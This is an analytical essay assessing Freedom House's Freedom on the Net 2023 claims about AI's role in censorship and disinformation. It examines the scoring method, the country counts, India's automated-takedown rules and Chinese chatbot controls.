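# "The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence": Freedom on the Net 2023 on Censorship and Disinformation

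## How Freedom House scores internet freedom and what drove the 2023 decline

Freedom House, a nonprofit organisation in Washington, publishes a yearly study of human rights online. The thirteenth edition, *Freedom on the Net 2023* (2023), scores 70 countries from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free). These countries hold 88 percent of the world's internet users. The edition covers events between June 2022 and May 2023. It was released on 4 October 2023, according to *Attacks On Free Expression Online 'Grew More Common' Around The World* (2023) by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

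*Freedom on the Net 2023* contains separate country reports and a main essay on global trends, "The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence". In the essay, Allie Funk, Adrian Shahbaz and Kian Vesteinsson (2023), all of Freedom House, argue that AI has increased the scale, speed and efficiency of digital repression. They rely heavily on two country counts. People used generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt) to distort political or social information in at least 16 countries, and governments in at least 22 required or pushed platforms to moderate content automatically. Freedom House used a different method for these counts than for its 0–100 scores, which matters a good deal when assessing how AI affected internet freedom that year.

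### From questions to a score

A country's score is the sum of its points on 21 questions, which fall into three groups:

- **A. Obstacles to access** (5 questions, 25 points): infrastructure, prices, shutdowns, control over service providers and the independence of regulators.
- **B. Limits on content** (8 questions, 35 points): blocking, forced deletion, self-censorship, manipulation of information and the freedom to organise online.
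- **C. Violations of user rights** (8 questions, 40 points): speech laws, prosecutions, surveillance, violence and hacking.

Each question is worth between three and six points, and a freer situation earns more. Question A3, for instance, is worth six points and concerns government control over connectivity. Researchers consider whether the authorities slow or cut the internet during protests or elections, and whether they block whole social media platforms. Nearly 100 such subquestions guide the scoring, though they carry no points themselves and not all of them apply to every country. A country that totals 70 or more is rated Free, 40 to 69 Partly Free, and 39 or less Not Free.

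Freedom House staff invite at least one outside researcher or local group per country, train them in the method, and receive a draft report from them. The researchers then attend a regional review meeting, where participants critique one another's draft scores and adjust them according to set coding guidelines. Finally, staff edit and fact-check every report and review all the scores again to keep them comparable between countries. More than 85 analysts and advisers took part in the 2023 edition. The researchers for 19 countries, including Belarus, China and Russia, asked to remain anonymous.

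A score is a structured judgement by people who know the country. Freedom House aims to rate the rights and freedoms that individuals enjoy in practice, whether a state or a company is responsible for them. A blocked news site counts against a country whether an official or an automated classifier identified it.

Freedom House staff compiled the AI counts separately from the country scores. For the main essay, they identified several ways in which AI had worsened digital repression and then gathered information on them across the 70 countries. They drew partly on the country reports, did further research, and consulted outside sources, including the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI; Graphika, a firm that investigates influence campaigns; and the Open Observatory of Network Interference, which measures website blocking. The report's web page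 offers one data file for the country scores and another for the essay and its graphics. The scoring formula does not include the AI counts, so appearing in either count did not in itself lower a country's score.

### What lowered the scores

Conditions worsened in 29 countries and improved in 20, leaving 21 with no net change. Freedom House's *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023), the edition's press release, lists the five largest drops as five points in Iran, four in the Philippines, and three each in Belarus, Costa Rica and Nicaragua.

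Iran's score fell from 16 to 11, a loss of almost a third. The decline came amid the nationwide protests that followed Jina Mahsa Amini's death in custody in September 2022. Freedom House's country report, *Iran*, gives a short reason for each changed score. Five questions dropped from one point to zero, which accounts for the whole decline.

| Question | Points available | Reason for the drop from 1 to 0 |
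|---|---:|---|
| A3: control over connectivity | 6 | Authorities repeatedly cut or disrupted connections in response to the protests |
| B5: manipulation of online information | 4 | The regime used its "cyberbattalions" to sway opinion and discredit journalists and activists |
| C3: penalties for online activity | 6 | More arrests over protest-related posts, and several executions partly over online content |
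| C5: state surveillance | 6 | Reports of data interception, access to encrypted communications and tracking of mobile users |
| C7: intimidation and violence | 5 | Harassment, deadly violence and torture in detention to silence internet users |

None of the five reasons mentions AI. The surveillance finding rests largely on investigations by the Intercept, a news site, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. They described a program called SIAM, which lets Iran's telecommunications regulator slow an individual phone's connection and track its owner's movements. SIAM requires access to the mobile network but not machine learning. The same part of the country report does include uses of AI, though Freedom House did not give them as the reason for taking away a point. It describes facial recognition aimed at women who broke the hijab laws. Managers of Rubika, a domestic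 messaging app, also said they used AI to remove "immoral" content, but nobody had verified this.

The Iranian figures also show a limit of the scale. Authorities blocked WhatsApp and Instagram, the last international social media platforms still accessible in the country, and the main essay describes this early in its account of the decline. The blocks did not lower Iran's score on B1, the question about blocking and filtering, because that score was already zero.

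The Philippines' score fell from 65 to 61. Freedom House's 2022 country report, *Philippines*, breaks the 65 into 17 points for access, 26 for content and 22 for user rights. In June 2022 the outgoing president, Rodrigo Duterte, used an antiterrorism law to block 27 websites, including several critical news outlets. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., left the order in place, and in October signed a law requiring everyone to register their SIM cards under their real names. BenarNews' *Internet freedom in Philippines deteriorated sharply in 2022* also cited legal actions for alleged cyberlibel, including one against the news site Rappler. The Philippine Star (2023) highlighted physical assaults, politicised lawsuits and red-tagging, in which people accuse a journalist or activist of links to communist groups.

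Belarus's score fell from 28 to 25, mainly because of limits on content. In the 2022 edition, Freedom House's *Belarus* gave the country 12 points for access, 10 for content and 6 for user rights. A year later, Freedom House gave it 13 for access, 7 for content and 5 for user rights. The government blocked more independent media, made wider use of laws against "extremist" material and stepped up arbitrary arrests. A court also sentenced the editor in chief and the general director of TUT.by, the largest independent outlet, to 12 years in prison each.

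Nicaragua's score fell three points for similar reasons. President Daniel Ortega's government made prisoners, some jailed partly for online criticism, choose between prison and exile without their citizenship. Bishop Rolando Álvarez refused to leave and received a 26-year sentence for offences that included broadcasting prayers on social media about the crackdown on Catholic clergy.

Costa Rica was unusual among the countries whose scores fell because it remained one of the best performers in the index. Funk and colleagues connect its decline to the new administration of President Rodrigo Chaves, which harassed journalists and opposition politicians, and to reports of growing self-censorship. The health minister resigned in February 2023 after it emerged that she had paid someone to harass journalists at three news outlets on social media.

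The gains also had ordinary causes. Sri Lanka improved the most because its authorities did not repeat the social media blocks they imposed during protests in April 2022. The United Arab Emirates gained two points when Zoom and other communications platforms became accessible, according to Freedom House's *Internet Freedom in the Middle East Remained Restricted in 2023* (2023).

### How much of the decline AI explains

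The published checklist allows a rough test. Only three of the 21 questions contain a subquestion about automation, advanced technology or AI:

- **B1, blocking and filtering (6 points).** Researchers consider whether the state acquires advanced technology to automate censorship or widen its reach, or makes service providers acquire it.
- **B5, manipulation of information (4 points).** They consider whether officials or others covertly use people, companies or automated systems to amplify favoured narratives or smears.
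- **C5, state surveillance (6 points).** They consider whether the state uses AI and other advanced technology to watch people online without proper oversight.

Questions B1, B5 and C5 are together worth 16 points out of 100, but most of their subquestions have nothing to do with AI. Automation or AI is mentioned in one of five subquestions under B1, one of six under B5 and one of ten under C5. The rest cover such things as ordinary website blocking, bribes to journalists, spyware and police searches of phones. If every subquestion counted equally within its question, the three that mention automation or AI would be worth 1.2, 0.7 and 0.6 points, or about 2.5 points in total. Freedom House does not score countries this way, so the figure only illustrates how little of the checklist refers to AI by name.

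AI could also affect scores on other questions. A law that pushes platforms into automated removal would mainly affect B2 and B3, which cover forced deletion and the fairness of restrictions. Fabricated videos could lower B7, on the diversity and reliability of information. Fear of AI surveillance could lower B4, on self-censorship, and a sexual deepfake used against an activist could count under C7. Adding these five questions brings the total to 37 points. Each of them, too, covers much besides AI, so one cannot tell from a lower score which technology contributed to it.

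Iran had the largest drop of the year, at five points. Two of those points fell under B5 and C5, so judging by the checklist alone, AI could account for at most two. Going by the reasons Freedom House gave, it accounts for none. The causes named for the other four countries (blocking orders, prison terms, SIM registration and paid harassment) also suggest that AI did not drive their declines, although these come from general accounts of the year and not from a reason for each lost point. AI may have lowered a score in some of the 24 countries with smaller declines, and checking this would require reading the explanation for each changed score.

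The index could understate AI's role because some countries' scores had little or no room left to fall. After the 2023 changes, Iran scored zero on B1, B5 and C5, so better automated censorship or surveillance could not lower those scores further. Freedom House's *Internet Freedom in the Asia-Pacific Region Declined in 2023* (2023) put China at 9 points and Myanmar at 10, after losses of one and two points respectively. The essay gives technically advanced authoritarian states a leading role in AI censorship, and China, the clearest example, has one of the scores with the least room to fall.

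The other reason is that AI, according to Funk and colleagues, makes censorship more precise and harder to detect. If they are right, the country researchers will have missed some of it. This is a fair reason to be cautious about a low estimate, but we can't use it to calculate a higher one.

Over the previous ten years, the average score on content manipulation (question B5) fell more than that on any other question in the index. Generative AI cannot account for most of that fall, because ChatGPT and Bard appeared only during the 2023 coverage period. Older forms of automation may well have contributed. The essay mentions bot accounts that smeared activists and platform algorithms that promoted inflammatory content over reliable information, but according to the essay, "much of the work is still done by humans".

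*Freedom on the Net 2023* opens by saying that advances in AI "are amplifying a crisis for human rights online", on an internet "already under serious threat". It describes the year's major declines as part of "a surge of crude digital repression". Shortly after publication, Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023) said that more traditional repression which "had little to do with AI" had also endangered internet freedom that year. The press release makes a stronger claim, that innovations in AI "contributed to" the thirteenth consecutive yearly decline. The explanations published for the five largest drops do not support this causal claim. "Amplifying" is easier to defend, because a government can use AI to censor faster or more cheaply in a year when its score falls for other reasons or does not fall at all.

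## Generative AI and disinformation in 16 countries

In the main essay, Funk and colleagues wrote that AI tools for generating text, images or audio "were utilized in at least 16 countries" to distort political or social matters. They did not specify who used the tools in that sentence, and the essay's examples include an opposition leader, accounts tied to two American primary campaigns, and several fakes whose makers nobody has identified. The common paraphrase that 16 governments used the tools is therefore wrong, as is the statement in Gizmodo's *Generative AI Is the Newest Tool in the Dictator’s Handbook* that "political leaders" in 16 countries did.

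In at least 47 of the 70 countries, Freedom House found progovernment commentators, people paid or directed to covertly manipulate online discussion in a government's favour. That was double the number a decade earlier. This count covers human work and does not require any use of AI. In its press release, Freedom House kept it separate from the 16-country finding on generative AI and used "governments" as the subject of the 47-country finding only.

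The report's own graphics somewhat blur the distinction between the 16 countries and the 47. The PDF edition shows the two figures side by side under a heading about harnessing AI, with examples from five countries. Two of those examples, as described, involve no AI. In Myanmar, the military ordered thousands of soldiers to amplify pro-junta messages and harass critics. In Angola, an Israeli company called Mind Force ran a network of accounts that supported the ruling party. Menos Fios' *Angola entre os países com mais discursos pró-governo manipulados online* accordingly presented Mind Force as an example of AI in disinformation.

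### From cheap content to an audience

Generative AI helps disinformation campaigns mainly with producing content, rather than distributing it. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Manufacturing Deceit* describes how models quickly and cheaply produce convincing false images of public figures, and how automation reduces the staff needed to make such material in bulk. A small group can now do work that once required writers, translators and video editors.

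Distributing AI-generated disinformation depends on networks that existed before ChatGPT. Funk and colleagues predicted that commentators and the companies behind them would adopt generative tools and spread the output through accounts they already ran, but for the coverage period they mostly document the networks themselves.

Many of these operations are commercial. A ministry or campaign that hires a firm can deny involvement, and it gains the firm's technical skill and access to niche audiences. An investigation by Forbidden Stories, the Guardian and Haaretz described an Israeli firm known as Team Jorge, which reportedly had a platform that wrote text from keywords and promoted it through fake accounts. One of its campaigns cast doubt on serious allegations, including torture, against a former head of criminal investigations in Mexico. Meta traced the Angolan accounts to Mind Force in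 August 2022, and a Mind Force employee publicly named the Angolan government as a client. Russia's Doppelgänger operation, which had links to a loose group of companies and nonprofits, copied the look of German, French, British, Italian and American news outlets to spread false stories about sanctions and Ukrainian refugees.

Unlike fake accounts, influencers already have an audience that trusts them. Before Nigeria's February 2023 election, political actors paid influencers to falsely link candidates to militant or separatist groups, and one influencer reportedly received up to $45,000. In Kenya, influencers manipulated the trending lists in August 2022 to boost a hashtag that attacked the head of the electoral commission.

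Team Jorge's is the only one of these operations that the essay describes as using automatic writing. The rest worked without generative AI, so cheaper text and images would reduce only part of their costs. In Context's *AI supercharges disinformation and censorship, report warns*, Karen Rebelo of BOOM Live, an Indian fact-checking organisation, called generative AI a "force multiplier" for misinformation. She also said political parties and their proxies were its biggest spreaders in India.

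### The cases behind the number

The essay does not list all 16 countries, but the cases in the report suggest that they include Pakistan, Nigeria, the United States, Venezuela, Brazil and France. Menos Fios adds China, the United Kingdom and Canada. Kyrgyzstan, India and Ethiopia also come up in the discussion of AI, but it is less clear whether Freedom House counted them.

| Case | Who made or spread it | What it showed | How firm the attribution is |
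|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, May 2023 | Imran Khan, a former prime minister in opposition, shared it | A woman facing riot police | Firm for Khan's sharing it; the image's maker is unnamed |
| Nigeria, February 2023 | Unknown | Audio of an opposition presidential candidate supposedly planning to rig the vote | None |
| United States, Trump and Fauci | Ron DeSantis's side in the Republican primary | Three fabricated images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, mixed with three real photos | Firm to accounts affiliated with the campaign |
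| United States, February 2023 | Unknown | President Biden making transphobic remarks | None; Freedom House presumes the motive |
| Venezuela, early 2023 | Clients of the AI company Synthesia made it; state media spread it | Invented news anchors praising the government's record | Firm for the distribution; the clients are unnamed |
| Wolf News, aimed at the United States | Pro-Beijing accounts | Invented news anchors with messages favourable to the Chinese Communist Party | The research firm Graphika identified the campaign; who ordered it is not stated |
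| Brazil, October 2022 | Unknown | A trusted news outlet reporting that Jair Bolsonaro led the polls | None |
| France, March 2023 | Unknown | Police beating an elderly man during protests | None |
| Kyrgyzstan | A troll operation supporting the party Mekenim Kyrgyzstan | Up to 150 fake profiles a day, for $350,000 | Weak: a fact-checking site quoted party sources |

The clearest link to a state is in Venezuela, where, according to the essay, state outlets distributed the videos. The essay does not establish who commissioned them. Freedom House went further in an article published the day after the report, writing that the technology was allowing Venezuelan "authorities" to build on their older methods of manipulation.

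Some of the other items are weaker examples of deception than their inclusion in the count suggests. Khan's video was mostly footage of supporters chanting and holding up his picture. According to Gizmodo, the AI-generated part was a still at the end. Trump used faked audio of George Soros, Adolf Hitler and the Devil to mock the faltering launch of DeSantis's campaign on Twitter. Hardly anyone would have thought the recording was genuine. The report's summary gives a looser version of the finding, in which the purposes of AI use include influencing public debate. Trump's audio fits that version better than the one about distorting information.

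Freedom House's country report on Kyrgyzstan dates the automated profiles to the 2020 elections, more than a year before the coverage period began. The case may appear in the 2023 edition because the fact-checking site Factcheck.kg published the story in 2022. If Freedom House included Kyrgyzstan among the 16 countries on this basis alone, the count is one too high for the coverage period.

Freedom House also corrected its account of the Venezuelan videos. The essay originally said Synthesia produced them, and a photo caption said the company created the nonexistent channel House of News Español. On 21 November 2023 Freedom House amended the online text to explain that clients had made the broadcast with Synthesia's tool, a use the company said violated its terms of service. The PDF edition still has the old wording, and even the corrected essay introduces the case by claiming that AI companies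 "are already being enlisted" for state-linked campaigns. Synthesia's safeguards failed to stop the misuse, but nothing in the essay indicates that the company knowingly worked for Venezuela.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they have a reason to doubt real evidence too. Someone caught on a genuine recording can exploit this doubt by claiming that the recording is fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

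In April 2023, leaked audio captured Palanivel Thiagarajan, a prominent official of the ruling party in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, disparaging his colleagues. He said the clips were machine generated, but independent researchers concluded that at least one was authentic. Because the false statement was his denial, the case is good evidence of the liar's dividend rather than of AI-made disinformation.

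After a ruling-party member was killed in Ethiopia's Amhara region in April 2023, state-affiliated media released audio that supposedly tied a militia to the killing. One organisation reported that the recordings had been manipulated with AI. A fact-checking group then accused that organisation of being fake. The public had no reliable way to tell whether the audio or the report about it was false.

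Honest mistakes can cause similar trouble. Gizmodo cites researchers who believe that a mistaken suspicion about a video of Gabon's then president, Ali Bongo, helped set off a political uprising. People can also cause this trouble deliberately by mixing fake images with real ones. The DeSantis video showed six pictures of Trump and Fauci, three of them fabricated, and a viewer who learned this had reason to distrust the real ones too.

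Exposing a fake does not always end its influence. During Turkey's 2023 election campaign, a widely shared video used ordinary editing to splice clips together so that an outlawed Kurdish militant group appeared to support the opposition candidate. President Erdoğan promoted the video as substantially true while apparently conceding that someone might have doctored it.

### How the count could be wrong

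Funk and colleagues think 16 countries is probably an undercount. Fact-checkers struggle to tell whether an item came from an AI model, partly because many AI companies do not require labels on their output. Tracing an item to its maker is even harder. Another good reason is that a country needs only one qualifying item to be counted, and anyone with an internet connection could use an image generator by early 2023. It would be surprising if people in only 16 of 70 countries had used one to make a political fake over a full year.

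The count could also be too high. A fact-checker may mistake ordinary editing for AI, or a politician may lie that a genuine recording was made with AI, as Thiagarajan apparently did. Freedom House drew partly on outside reports and incident databases, so it could have repeated such mistakes. A single mistake would be enough to add a country with no other case. The essay also gives no rule for counting cases that cross borders. Wolf News targeted American viewers with pro-Beijing messages, so it could count for the United States, China or both.

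The count of 16 countries seems much more likely to be too low than too high, but this makes it less informative about harm. If one fake image is enough to include a country, a more complete search would probably push the total towards 70 without revealing any worse abuse. The countries identified so far include the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada, all of which have many journalists and researchers looking for fakes, so the count may partly reflect where people look.

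Neither number measures reach or effect. An image that circulated in France for a few days adds one country to the count, and so does a state broadcaster's series of videos. Wolf News qualified as a notable case even though Funk and colleagues describe its videos as poor in quality and limited in reach. Freedom House also calculated that 68 percent of internet users live in countries where authorities deployed progovernment commentators, but this figure does not measure how many of those users saw or believed a manipulated post.

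### Whether AI "supercharged" disinformation

In the 2023 report, generative AI supercharges disinformation according to a chapter title, threatens to do so according to the key findings, and is "slowly beginning to enhance" existing campaigns according to the infographic's caption. The caption's wording fits the published cases best.

Surveys show that many people share the alarm in the chapter title. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, cites a survey in eight countries in which 84 percent of respondents worried that people would use AI to produce fakes. In a survey of AI researchers, 86 percent expressed significant or extreme concern about AI's role in spreading false information. These surveys measure worry, so they can't show whether disinformation campaigns became more effective.

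In *Misinformation Reloaded?*, published in October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown. They said more false content would matter little because it was already plentiful and most people consumed little of it. Better fakes would add little because crude ones already satisfied people who wanted to believe them. Personalised messages would still have to reach their targets, and research had found only limited effects from political microtargeting. Their argument was also a prediction, since it relied on studies of earlier media, but it had more evidence behind it than the prediction of a surge.

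*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, covers 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that WIRED had collected. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For the deceptive cases, they judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. The sample has the same weakness as Freedom House's count, since it contains only cases that someone noticed, and it doesn't show how many votes changed. Still, the findings suggest that counting AI incidents is a poor way to measure deception.

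Sexual deepfakes and harassment are still harmful. A fabricated pornographic video can drive a person out of public life even if every viewer knows it is false. Someone made such videos of the American disinformation expert Nina Jankowicz during the coverage period, as others had done to the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in 2018. By the time of Freedom House's 2026 edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, lawmakers had begun to address AI problems including impersonation and harassment.

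MIT Technology Review's *Propagandists are using AI too* covers OpenAI's first disclosure, in May 2024, of covert influence networks among its users. The five networks, which included operators from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, used the models to write comments in several languages and turn news articles into Facebook posts. OpenAI reported that this did not meaningfully increase their audiences.

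*An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025) describes later cases. Before Ghana's December 2024 election, a network of bots posted messages written with ChatGPT in support of the governing party. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025, government-linked influencers and commenters in India and Pakistan posted waves of inflammatory AI-generated material that drowned out reliable news. Both cases are more closely linked to a government or ruling party than most of the 2023 examples.

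The best evidence on how AI affects a working propaganda outlet comes from *Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus by Morgan Wack and colleagues. They studied a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, participants found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. These results are close to what Freedom House had predicted. The study does not show that the extra articles changed opinion among the site's real readers, who chose what to click on.

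Manipulation by human commentators has also continued. In its 2024 edition, Freedom House found progovernment commentators manipulating information in at least 21 of 41 countries that held or prepared for national elections. Vesteinsson and Baker attribute the long decline in their manipulation indicator mainly to paid commenters, automated accounts and pressure on online media to follow the government's line. They also record small improvements in Angola and Zimbabwe in 2024–25, because government-linked manipulation appeared less common there. AI tools had become cheaper and better by then, so the availability of technology alone cannot determine how much manipulation a country has.

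Conversations with chatbots may matter more than fake images. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by as much as 51 percent, and prompting it differently increased it by up to 27 percent. Personalising the message had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. These experiments are much stronger evidence of influence than anything in the 16-country count, and they weaken any case for complacency based on the 2024 elections. However, the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot. Most propagandists would first have to persuade people to do that, although a government that controls the chatbots its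 citizens already use would not.

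## Automated censorship and state control of chatbots

In the main essay, Funk and colleagues found that governments in at least 22 countries required social media companies to use automated moderation, "either explicitly or indirectly". Governments did so indirectly by setting tight deadlines for removing banned material. Automated moderation is software that detects posts and removes or restricts them, by matching known files or classifying new ones.

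Freedom House's publications differ on the number of countries. The key findings on the report's web page give 21, while the essay on the same page, the PDF edition and the press release give 22. A difference in wording matters more. The key findings refer to laws that "mandate or incentivize" the use of machine learning, but the press release refers only to laws that "mandate" it. The press release overstates the finding, because a law that sets a short deadline can give companies an incentive to automate without mentioning software.

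The essay names only some of the 22 countries. It discusses India, Vietnam and Nigeria. India and Nigeria hold competitive elections, and Freedom House rated them Partly Free (50 and 60 points). It rated Vietnam Not Free (22 points). The count is based on legal requirements rather than actual removals, so a country could be included without any evidence that a platform had automatically removed a post.

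### From a legal ban to an automatic removal

The process usually starts with an ordinary speech law:

1. The law bans a broad category of speech. In Vietnam the category is "toxic" content, which in practice takes in dissent and independent reporting.
2. An official notifies a platform about a post.
3. The notice starts a deadline, and the company risks a penalty if it misses it.
4. The company turns to software to keep up. Matching software finds copies of a file that the company has already removed. A classifier estimates how likely a new post is to fall into the banned category, so it can catch posts that no official has seen.
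5. The software removes lawful posts along with the banned ones.
6. The user sees that the platform has restricted a post, but often not that a government wanted it gone.

Companies remove lawful posts partly because they face penalties for leaving up banned ones. If leaving up a banned post costs a company nine times as much as removing a lawful one, the company minimizes its expected costs by removing every post with more than a 10 percent chance of being illegal, even though most posts near that threshold are lawful. Technical errors add to these removals, especially with slang and languages other than English.

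A deadline explains less of this than the essay suggests. The notice already identifies the post, so a company with enough staff can remove it within a day or two without detection software. Short deadlines do discourage careful review, and a large number of notices would make some automation unavoidable. But a company needs automated detection only when it has to look for posts that nobody has reported.

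Funk and colleagues argue that automation may ease the digital dictator's dilemma, in which an undemocratic ruler must weigh the benefits of online controls against the public anger they cause. If a government blocks all of Instagram, millions of people notice at once and know whom to blame. Most people never notice when software removes selected posts, and those who do may blame the company. This is plausible, but the essay offers no evidence that people in the 22 countries were less angry or held their governments less responsible.

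### India, Vietnam and Nigeria

| Rules | Time to remove a post after notice | Position on automation | Evidence of automated removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2021 | 36 hours | Large platforms should "endeavour" to find identical copies | A BBC documentary, with no figure for copies removed |
| India, February 2026 | 3 hours | Large platforms must find and block identical copies | Meta restricted 5.44 million items in six months |
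| Vietnam, August 2022 | One day | Authorities later demanded that companies use AI | No figures in the essay |
| Nigeria, October 2022 | 48 hours | None mentioned in the essay | Enforcement unclear |

According to the essay, India's 2021 IT Rules required large platforms to use AI-based tools on broadly defined content, such as speech that could undermine public order or morality, and on anything officials had already ordered removed. The relevant clause, Rule 4(4), was weaker and narrower. It called on large platforms to "endeavour to deploy technology-based measures", as quoted by EFF, an American digital rights group. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* lists two targets: depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and information identical to material already blocked by order. Officials could order removals on grounds of public order or morality, so those grounds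 affected the filter only indirectly. A 2018 draft, quoted by the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, was closer to Freedom House's description because it said platforms "shall deploy" automated tools.

The essay's Indian example has a similar problem. In early 2023 the authorities ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict a BBC documentary about communal violence in Gujarat when Narendra Modi was the state's chief minister. Funk told TIME (2023) that the platforms would now have to remove "every single post that mentions" the film, which she called "censorship in perpetuity". But the rule concerned identical content, so it could cover another upload of the film but not a post discussing it.

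The documentary was clearly censored, but it is a weak example of automated censorship because Rule 4(4) may not have applied to it. That rule covers copies of material removed under another clause, Rule 3(1)(d), whereas Funk's co-author Vesteinsson told Hendrix in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression* (2023) that the order was a use of emergency powers.

Vietnam fits the count better. Its Ministry of Public Security can block a platform that fails to remove "toxic" content within a day of being notified, and the authorities have since explicitly told companies to use AI to remove it. They have also reportedly made Meta remove all criticism of certain Communist Party officials, which Meta could hardly do by waiting for notices about individual posts.

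Nigeria is the weakest of the three cases. Its code of practice gave companies 48 hours, longer than India did at the time, and Funk and colleagues could not tell how far it had been enforced after Bola Tinubu was elected president in February 2023. Companies still had reason to take the code seriously, because Tinubu's predecessor, Muhammadu Buhari, had blocked Twitter for seven months after it deleted a post in which he appeared to threaten separatists with violence.

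### India's 2026 amendments

India's rules have since moved much closer to what Freedom House described in 2023. On 10 February 2026, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology cut the time platforms have to obey a government takedown request from 36 hours to three. For sensitive content, the limit fell from 24 hours to two, according to SpicyIP's *Old Rule New Amnesia* (2026). The ministry also made Rule 4(4) binding, as Sinha explains in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (2026). Large platforms must now automatically find and block content "exactly identical" to material removed under Rule 3(1)(d). A platform that fails to do so could lose safe harbour, the legal immunity it has for users' posts.

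The amendments also added duties on AI-generated content. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026) reports that they took effect on 20 February and created a legal category, "synthetically generated information", that covers audio, images and video. Platforms must label such material prominently. The government dropped its initial proposal that the label fill 10 percent of an item's surface or duration, according to The Annapurna Express' *India tightens grip on social media with new 3-hour takedown rule*.

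In the first half of 2026, Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. According to the Reuters explainer *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026), a single order now starts an automated sweep for copies. Meta attributes the rise to software that finds "100% identical copies", not to more orders.

Government figures make this believable. Between March and July, Indian agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses through Sahyog, an online portal for takedown requests. Even if all of them had gone to Meta, the company's restrictions would outnumber them by about 18 to one. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and agencies can also send orders outside Sahyog.

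If Meta's description is accurate, the increase came from file matching, which does not need machine learning. Making the rule binding had a far larger effect than any AI advance Freedom House describes in its account of moderation.

The Delhi High Court is now considering whether Meta's software matches only exact copies. On 25 November Manu Jain, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing, asked the court to strike down the rule. According to his petition, Meta had made birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes unavailable in India that had only the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi in common. Meta's software may have matched a reused photograph and ignored the new text around it, or searched for more than exact copies. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January. LiveLaw, a legal news outlet,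 has brought its own challenge after Instagram took down its videos about Supreme Court proceedings.

The dispute also partly tests the dictator's dilemma argument, although India has an elected government. Protesters went to Meta's offices in three cities, and billboards showed Mark Zuckerberg in the uniform of the Hindu nationalist organisation behind the ruling party. Meta took much of the blame, which fits the argument. But the billboards tied the company to the ruling party, and Jain's petition names two ministries alongside Meta.

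Some users blamed the government directly. In July, Instagram temporarily blocked access in India to the account of the Cockroach Janata Party, a satirical protest movement. The party's founder accused Modi of taking the account down (Iyer, 2026, *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*). Automation on this scale has not hidden the state's role, partly because Meta publishes its takedown totals.

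### Useful moderation and censorship

Platforms use automated moderation everywhere, including in countries with strong protections for speech. It removes child sexual abuse imagery and graphic violence that would otherwise traumatise human moderators, and it helps to detect influence operations. Funk and colleagues accept these uses but object to laws that apply the same tools to political, social and religious speech.

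India's Rule 4(4) covers both uses in one clause. Matching works well for child abuse images because a copy is illegal wherever someone posts it. It is less suited to political videos and cartoons, whose meaning depends on context, since one person may post a file as propaganda and another may post the same file to report on it or criticise it.

The Indian government says that most takedowns in the past two years targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences related to women and children. In *Blocked, never told why*, Surya and Usmani contrast this with an analysis by the Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, which found that most of the content taken down after a youth protest in May 2026 was political. Both claims could be true, since they cover different periods. Neither the government nor the centre breaks down Meta's 5.44 million restrictions, so the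 share of lawful political speech among them is unknown. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the authorities had ordered platforms, without any transparent process, to block scores of posts critical of the government, particularly posts about Modi.

Freedom House recommends requiring audits, more openness about how algorithms work, and notice, explanation and appeal for users. In India, the rules did not oblige anyone to notify users of a takedown order, but a High Court held that natural justice requires notice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). In December the ministry asked platforms to share takedown notices with the users affected, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

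That advisory does not cover orders under Section 69A, which separately lets the government block content on specified grounds. It may also do little to help people whose posts the software restricts as copies, because no official notice names those posts.

### Control of chatbots

The 22-country count covers social media moderation only. Funk and colleagues treat chatbots separately, and most of their evidence comes from China.

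A chatbot trained on text from the global internet could tell people things that their government has censored elsewhere. The essay gives no example of anyone getting around censorship this way, but Chinese regulators acted early to prevent it. In February 2023, they ordered the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT out of their services, including third-party apps offered through them. Apple removed more than 100 apps similar to ChatGPT from its Chinese app store to comply with local rules.

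China controls domestic chatbots at several stages. Suppliers need official approval, and the Cyberspace Administration of China approved 41 of them in June 2023, just after the report's coverage period. Companies must ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, as the Communist Party defines those terms. The finished product must adhere to "core socialist values" and exclude content the party considers undesirable. Restricting the training data limits what a model learns, and controls on its answers can block forbidden material it learned anyway.

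Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army killed prodemocracy protesters in 1989. Chinese chatbots also repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims about Taiwan. The Taiwan answers better support the essay's argument that AI makes censorship harder to detect, because a one-sided answer doesn't show users that a subject is off limits, as a refusal does.

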